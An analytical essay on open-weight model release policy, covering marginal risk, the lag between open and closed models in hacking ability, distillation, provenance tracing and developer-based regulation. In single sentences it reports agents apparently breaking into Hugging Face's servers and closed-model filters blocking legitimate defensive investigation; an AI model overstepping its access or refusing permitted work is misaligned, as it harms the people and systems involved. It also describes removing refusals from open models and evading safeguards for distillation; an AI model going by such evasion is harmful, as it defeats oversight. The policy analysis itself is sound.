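OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking gpt-oss was safe to release. The adapted model stayed below the High level in the worst-case test, and anyone could already download models nearly as good at biology. The second reason could hold even if gpt-oss were quite dangerous, provided the existing models were about as dangerous.

### What marginal risk measures

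The risk that a release adds to what people can already do is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack in a given year is 10% without a new open model and 12% with it. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 2 percentage points, even if the model could carry out the whole attack by itself, because most of the attackers would have succeeded with other tools. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

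In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and give evidence of the risk that open models add. The claimant should also say how easily society could defend itself against this added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to establish the added, or marginal, risk of open models. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department used the same reasoning when it advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being.

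How much an open release adds depends on what counts as already available. A closed model with filters gives an ordinary user less than its full ability. Fable 5.1, for example, runs on a model that is very good at hacking, but it gives most people about as much hacking help as the older Opus 4.8. An open model as good as Fable's underlying model would therefore add a lot, even though customers could already pay to use Fable. The baseline should also include altered copies of open models, which can reduce how much a new release adds. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's refusals.

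A model can be well above a capability threshold and still have low marginal risk, meaning that its release adds almost no risk because similar models can already be downloaded. Low marginal risk is therefore a reason to release a model, but it doesn't show that the model belongs in a low tier.

### How developers use the comparison

OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A specially trained version of gpt-oss beat the best of three existing open models on three of the four main tests, by one to seven points, so the conclusion depends on what "significantly" means. The other models had no such training, which might have raised their scores too, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of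 gpt-oss. OpenAI asked the question only about biology, so the comparison does not support the release where hacking is concerned.

The comparison group has changed a great deal since then. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the Beam model's effect as "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. For biology, Beam's developer compared it with twelve open models, including GLM-5.3 from Z.AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, two of the strongest Chinese models of 2026. The twelve also include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Fifteen months earlier, in 2025, OpenAI had defended gpt-oss by pointing to the open models then available.

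Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a release. They propose that an open model that exceeds the best closed models get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at the same level should get standard tests, and one well below it only a simplified evaluation. They also want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method, rather than rely on an earlier assessment.

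The framework's scale measures how far an open model is behind the closed frontier, but closed models have filters. If closed models improve quickly and an open model stays a year behind them, the open model would count as well below the frontier and get a light review, even though it might be the most dangerous model that anyone can use without restrictions. The distance from the strongest model that people can already use freely would be a better guide to marginal risk. The framework's lower capability thresholds for open models would catch some of these cases, but only if the simplified evaluation is good enough to show that a model has crossed one.

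### Small increases and the moving baseline

The comparison can go wrong even if every developer makes it honestly. In this invented example, the chance of a major attack in a year starts at 10%. A rule forbids any release that raises it "substantially", which the regulator interprets as more than 3 percentage points. Five developers then release one model each.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
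|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 14% | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 16% | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 18% | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every release by the five developers passes, but together the releases double the risk. The chain of reference models under the EU's Code has the same problem, but there a regulator could require one company to go back to its last fully assessed model. Here the five developers may be competitors in different countries.

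A regulator chooses one rule for all five developers, and this rule raises the risk by 10 points in total. A defender of the rule could say that it gives the right answer each time, which is true of each decision taken alone. When the fifth developer decides, the risk is already 18%, and holding back its model would lower it by only 2 points.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. If the regulator compares every release with the starting level, the second one already fails, at 4 points. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry works this way, measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The drawback is that a fixed baseline differs more each year from what is actually available. By the fifth release, the rule could stop a developer from publishing a model that is no better than four others anyone can download, which would deprive users of the model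 without making anyone safer.

An absolute ceiling instead limits the total risk. With a ceiling of 17%, the first three releases pass and the fourth does not. Tse and colleagues similarly propose that a threshold is crossed once the danger exceeds what society can absorb. Their ceiling can rise if, for instance, DNA suppliers screen orders better. However, nobody can measure the total risk to within a few percentage points, and a ceiling lets the first developers use up all the allowed risk. It also needs an exception for models that add no risk, or it would block harmless releases once the total had passed the limit.

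Regulators could also count releases together, for example by allowing all open models in a year to add a combined 5 points. The first two would use 4 points and the third would have to wait. This keeps the comparison up to date, but the total could still rise by up to 5 points every year, and someone would have to add up rival companies' releases. Tse and colleagues ask each developer to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold, which a developer can do alone but can't make its competitors do.

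Combining the ceiling with marginal risk would probably work best. The ceiling would determine whether a dangerous ability should be freely available at all, and marginal risk would determine whether holding back a particular model still achieves anything. The EU's AI Office seems to be moving toward this approach, since it accepts a competitor's release as a reason for taking more risk only in exceptional circumstances.

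### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are months behind closed ones rather than years, so the baseline moves quickly and regulators have little time to debate it. The best measurements of this lag are for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. It had been six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

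The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, ranging from those for technically trained people with little security experience to those for experts with ten or more years of it. Every model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February at every level.

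The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to carry out an entire attack. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same weakness. The model often completed the early stages of long attacks but never finished one.

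Other measurements mostly agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, tested the model separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used external data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

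| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

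The last row shows that "four to seven months" describes the best open model better than open models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it came out.

AISI lists several other caveats. It has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence. The ranges also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, which probably made them look slightly worse than they are. The results cover only hacking, and they do not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

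The size of the gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public exam in graduate-level science, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. A developer that compared only the public exam scores would wrongly conclude that an open copy of Mythos Preview would add almost nothing to what GLM-5.2 already offers.

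There is much less evidence on dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology, and that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, though none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but far more often than American ones. These differences matter little for a downloaded copy, because its owner can remove the refusals.

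### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open models appeared within weeks of AISI's study. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The Wire China reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that it replaced Claude Fable 5 within a day at the top of a well-known leaderboard for building web pages.

Kimi K3 was much further behind the best American models in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it produced no complete exploits, while the best models produced one for about 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate the lag in months, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

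Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. The best closed model succeeded in seven of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, twelve runs would give about the same chance:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^12 ≈ 0.72

One success in ten is a very rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. A real network might also have someone monitoring it who would notice the failed attempts.

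GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. AISI had been careful not to predict whether open models would repeat the jump of April 2026, but GLM-5.3 soon did, at least in the kind of capability it showed.

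Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has argued for stricter treatment of models like this one. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models. An independent group should repeat that comparison. The finding about hacking ability is easier to accept, because Z.AI had given that ability as its reason for the delay, and CAISI's assessment of 17 September also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking.

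### What a lag of a few months implies

A closed model's tier today is a forecast of what open models will be able to do soon:

date of open match ≈ release date of the closed model + lag

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for hacking. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, one will match it between March and June 2027. This forecast is uncertain because AISI measured the lag on weaker models and found it longer for attacks with many steps. But the forecast doesn't depend on the models sharing components. GLM-5.2 caught up with Claude models made by a different company, and nobody needed to know whether their architectures were similar to see that it had.

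The same capability also costs less by the time open-weight models have it. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

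The lag also puts a rough limit on the harm from a single release. If h is the extra harm per year while a model is the best one freely available, and m is the number of months until another open model matches it, then:

extra harm ≈ h × m / 12

Publishing the weights of a frontier model would bring the harm forward by perhaps four to seven months, so the extra harm would be about a third to a little over half of h. A model that only equals existing open models has an m of zero. This is a fair argument for many releases, but it assumes that the release would not change when the next open model arrives. Developers learn from each other's open models, so one release may speed up the next. If h is a pandemic, even four months of it is far too much.

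A small open model from a frontier developer should be compared with the best open models available on the day of release. If it is weaker than those models in every dangerous field, it adds very little, even if it shares most of its design with a closed model in the highest tier. But it raises the baseline for everyone if it is stronger in even one of those fields, however small it is. The developer should compare worst-case versions of all the models. Otherwise it will understate what attackers already have and overstate what its own model adds.

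### The dispute over open weights in 2026

By July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, NVIDIA and other technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging policymakers not to restrict such models. Early reports counted more than 70 signatories, and by 3 August there were over 270. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

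The letter argues that open models let small companies and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. Its security argument is more relevant to risk tiers: attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run and adapt themselves. The letter adds that closed models can also be stolen or fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but the filters on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open models instead.

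The moving baseline also supports the signatories' position. If the US restricted only American open models, Chinese ones would still determine how capable a model anyone can download. The restriction would reduce risk very little, and the signatories warn that it could drive innovation overseas.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

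Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who gains from wide access. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. This is the strongest argument on Anthropic's side. The signatories' best evidence comes from software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that way. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on cheaper rivals, but that has no bearing on whether the biological argument is right.

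Both sides want models tested, but they disagree about what should happen while evidence is missing. The letter calls for rigorous evaluation and for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether an open model adds risk. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable if the harm is small or reversible, but published weights can't be recalled, and the first demonstrated harm in biology could be an epidemic.

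China's government has encouraged open release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about the pace of AI. The Wire China says the policy has suited both Beijing and Chinese AI companies so far, but limits may now be necessary. Tse and colleagues argue that open release serves the public interest because poorer countries can study and adapt open models, keep sensitive data at home, and train the models in languages that commercial developers neglect. They also cite TC260, a Chinese standards body, which recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks and on prohibited uses.

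China's choices matter to developers elsewhere because Chinese models currently make up much of the baseline for comparing open releases. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. If China did restrict open releases, open models would probably fall further behind the frontier, and a small American open model that adds almost nothing to what is available today could become the most capable one available to download.

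## Shared know-how, outside distillation and rules that follow the developer

A small open model can help a rival company if its files reveal how a frontier developer builds its models, even if it gives attackers nothing they can't already download. A closed model can also help a rival that trains on its answers. In both cases, the danger comes from a stronger model that somebody else builds later, so tests of the current model can't measure it.

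### What an open release reveals

In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner, interim head of CSET and a former OpenAI board member, lists what AI companies have to protect: the models themselves, training data, hardware and "algorithmic secrets" (Toner, 2026). These secrets include architectures, training recipes, practical know-how and new research ideas.

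The main algorithmic secrets that an open release reveals are the architecture and how the model splits text into tokens. The files don't contain the training data, the order and settings of the training stages, the tasks used for reinforcement learning, or any record of failed experiments. A developer may separately choose to describe some of this in a technical report.

For most models, the architecture is worth little to a rival. In the experiments described earlier, most changes to a small transformer less than doubled its efficiency. An unpublished advance would be worth more. Suppose a secret design makes training three times as efficient, while the compute used in leading training runs grows 4.5-fold a year. A rival that copies the design gains as much as it would from this much growth in compute:

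12 × log(3) / log(4.5) ≈ 8.8 months

The real head start would be shorter if the rival was about to find the same idea. The released model's size hardly matters here, because a model with one billion parameters can reveal the design as fully as one with a hundred billion.

Open-weight models are also convenient teachers for distillation, because a rival can record the probability of every possible next token and needs no account with the developer. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models may be easier to distil from because people can modify and tinker with them.

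### Two risks from one release

The risk from publishing a model therefore has two parts:

risk of release = harm people do with the model + harm from models it helps others build sooner

A risk tier suits the first part, but the safeguards it requires don't address the second, because anyone who opens the model's file can see its layer structure, even if the model refuses every dangerous request.

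Know-how also spreads without a model release. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. A risk tier attached to a released model would not have prevented any of these thefts.

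The second risk fits better under rules on security and publication. Before releasing weights, a developer could check whether they reveal a method it would otherwise keep secret. If they do, it could delay the release or train the small model with a published design instead. This check has to be separate from the tier, because otherwise a model that passes every capability test could be released without anyone checking whether it reveals such a method.

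Such a rule would be hard to write into law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that lawmakers would struggle to say in advance which algorithms are dangerous, and that trying to do so could reveal secrets. They also ask what should happen if a regulated model discovers a better architecture and the developer uses it to train a new model below the compute threshold. If the new model inherits its predecessor's legal class, the next model, built on the new model's discoveries, might inherit it too, and the tier could eventually apply to everything the company makes.

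### Training on a rival's answers

A company can distil a rival's closed model without seeing its weights, because it needs only the model's answers to many prompts. Distillation lets the company shorten or skip some stages of its own work, most often producing training data, though Toner stresses that the company can't steal a whole model this way.

Distillation is an ordinary technique, which Google uses to make its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. The leading American developers forbid customers to use their models to train competing ones, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Companies there can still reach it through resellers that run networks of false accounts, or buy conversations that other people have had with it.

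Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese firms. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused the same three companies and four others, and gave much larger numbers.

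| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
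| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure; bought conversations from data vendors |

These figures count exchanges, not training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's filters spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.AI's staff then turned to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, choosing both because they thought the safeguards were weaker. If this account is right, filters can limit what a student model learns, and a developer that protects only its newest model leaves its other models available as teachers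 or graders.

The US government made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, StepFun and five of the seven that Anthropic had named. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the claims unfounded and said that distillation is common across the industry. The second point is fair. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026), OpenAI noted that Elon Musk had admitted in court that his company xAI used output from OpenAI's models to train its own.

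### How much distillation narrows the gap

Toner told the Senate there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Some of the evidence comes from outside the American companies. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which aim to acquire the reasoning abilities of Western models.

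It is much less clear how far distillation explains why Chinese models are only months behind. Toner thought it unlikely to be the only cause, or even the main one. Five months later, the three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They may have had secret evidence, but the reason they give is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much effort the companies put in rather than how much they gained.

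Some of the dates in the advisory also conflict. It says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, but I would not rely much on the advisory's account of which teacher model trained which student.

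Other observers are closer to Toner's view. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model an efficient start, but doubts that losing them would slow Chinese developers much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most of today's distillation as a form of synthetic data. On this view, distillation helps most when a company has no good way to produce such data itself.

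Distillation is also hard to separate from the other things these companies do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists it alongside industrial espionage and efforts to get more computing power, including smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the companies with the most compute have made many of the most important innovations, and that copying mainly helps the others catch up. A company that only copied would therefore stay behind, though perhaps not by much. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models have been about four months behind since January 2026.

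The White House was more sceptical of student models, saying in an April memorandum that those made by unauthorised distillation match the original on selected benchmarks but fall short of its full performance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, added that their abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the claim that they are inferior was out of date, citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1. Open models have kept up since, but this doesn't test Kratsios's prediction, because the distillation evidently continued.

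Anthropic makes the claim that matters most for risk tiers. It reports from its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also says that a student model can move towards dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about either. Better general reasoning could plausibly have that effect, and the letter-counting experiments offer some small-scale support. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it both sells the models in question and uses the allegations to argue for export controls. It could settle much of the argument by publishing a comparison of two students that differ only in whether they trained on Claude's answers.

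Compute thresholds would barely register any of this. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of answer, and the teacher used a trillion parameters per token, generating them took

1.51 × 10^11 tokens × 2 × 10^12 FLOP ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 3% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With answers ten times as long, it would be 30%.

### Proving where a model came from

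A rule that gives a student model its teacher's risk tier works only if a regulator can identify the teacher. How hard that is depends on whether the two models share weights.

Copied weights are fairly easy to recognise. Take a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If two models began from unrelated random numbers, the correlation between their matrices should be close to zero, with a typical chance deviation of

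1 / √16,800,000 ≈ 0.00024

Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about 40 times that, and a lightly fine-tuned or quantised copy would score close to 1. Someone could try to hide the connection by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour, so an examiner would have to match the units up first. Heavy pruning and long retraining make the comparison harder still.

The examiner also needs both sets of weights, and the parent model's are often secret. This matters under the EU's rules, which count the parent's training compute if a developer prunes a large model but not if it distils one. A developer could prune its closed model and claim to have distilled it, and outsiders would have only the small model to examine.

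Distillation into a new network leaves no such trace in the weights. An examiner has to look for signs in the student's behaviour, such as recurring phrases or responses in which it calls itself Claude. These are weak clues, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote, and a developer can collect it without contacting either company. Hidden preferences are no better as a marker, since in the number-list experiments they passed only weakly from Qwen to Llama.

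Even a good behavioural test would make many mistakes. Suppose a test detects 90% of a teacher's students and wrongly flags 5% of other models. Among 100 models, ten of them students, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag four or five, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

Anthropic relied mostly on evidence about accounts. In February it linked them to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This can be convincing evidence of who collected the answers, but it is weaker evidence of which model, if any, the company trained on them, and the records belong to a competitor. Shared resellers also make accounts harder to attribute. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A company that buys old conversations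 may not appear in the records of the teacher model's developer, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this practice as hard to stop.

A model can also be trained on the output of a model that was itself distilled. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. The three agencies say that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o. If some of that training carried over into K2.5, Inkling learned indirectly from an OpenAI model, through a model that anyone may download. Lambert notes that strong open teacher models make it harder to argue that a developer must have used Claude or GPT.

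Current methods for tracing a model's origin can support a rule about copied weights, provided the regulator can inspect both models, but not a rule about distillation. A distillation rule would mostly catch developers who disclose which models they distilled. Suspicion about a model's origin is still a good reason to test it, because testing a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than putting it in the wrong legal class.

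### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should define its scope by company. Under their sample wording, it would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a rule to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

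They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise banks partly because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. An AI model running on its developer's servers is more like the financial product, because new filters, tools or security failures can change its risk. Downloaded weights are more like the drug, so the comparison to banks is weakest for open models.

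A company-wide assessment would deal with several problems that come from judging models separately. Nobody would have to decide whether a distilled student is a new model or a version of its teacher. The developer would report regularly on new dangerous abilities in any model it trains, stores or offers, and report major decisions in between. The reports would cover internal models, which may never reach a release test.

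Rules that follow the developer would also cover combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, one a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and the other much weaker but with that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but they become dangerous when they work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a system of many small models running in parallel is safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

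The assessment could also cover security, staff vetting and internal oversight. The case for regulating developers is strongest here, because no property of a model shows whether an employee is copying its training code. The assessment need not expose trade secrets. Toner argues that the information governments most need, such as test results, the reasoning behind safety decisions and how the company uses AI in its own research, overlaps very little with what rivals would want to steal.

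California and New York base their rules partly on the developer. Their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar mix, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law, and call it a possible intermediate step. The invented companies below show how the two approaches differ.

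| Company | $1 billion research trigger | Heaviest duties in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue $5 billion, AI research $8 billion, model above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| No revenue yet, AI research $3 billion, model above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| Revenue $1 billion, AI research $2 billion, every model below 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| Revenue $40 million, AI research $60 million, dangerous student at 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
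| Retailer with revenue of $30 billion, AI research $100 million, small shopping assistant | Not covered | Not covered |

The second company shows the weakness of a revenue test, since a well-funded laboratory can build a frontier model before it sells anything. Research spending is a better way to identify the developers the law is meant to cover.

According to Lawfare, the federal executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics expect either that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would be stifling.

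### Small firms, modified models and harmless products

The fourth company in the table is the biggest problem for this approach, because it has a dangerous model and neither rule applies to it. Cheap distillation makes the problem more pressing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that highly dangerous abilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in the defence of critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

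Rules for developers also work poorly for open-weight models. Thousands of people may modify a released model, and hardly any of them will spend $1 billion or earn $500 million. The law can still require the original developer to test what others could build from the weights before publishing them, though a domestic law may be hard to enforce against a developer abroad.

Probably the easiest objection to answer is that large companies might escape these rules by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and there are so few companies at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. The revenue tests in California and New York count affiliates to prevent the same kind of avoidance.

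Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal doesn't require a frontier developer to give its harmless products the filters and security of its best system. If the developer also made a small model that corrects spelling, it would mention that model in its regular report, if at all, and keep its strictest measures for the models and secrets that need them. Requiring those measures for a spelling model would be absurd, but that is an objection only to a law that gives every product its maker's highest tier. Such a law could also discourage large developers from publishing small, useful models, while leaving a start-up free to release a more dangerous one.

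The developer's size is therefore a sensible basis for duties about security, internal models and company-wide reporting. But size alone isn't enough to decide whether the public should be able to download a particular model, so a small firm's capable distilled model needs the same release test as a large firm's.
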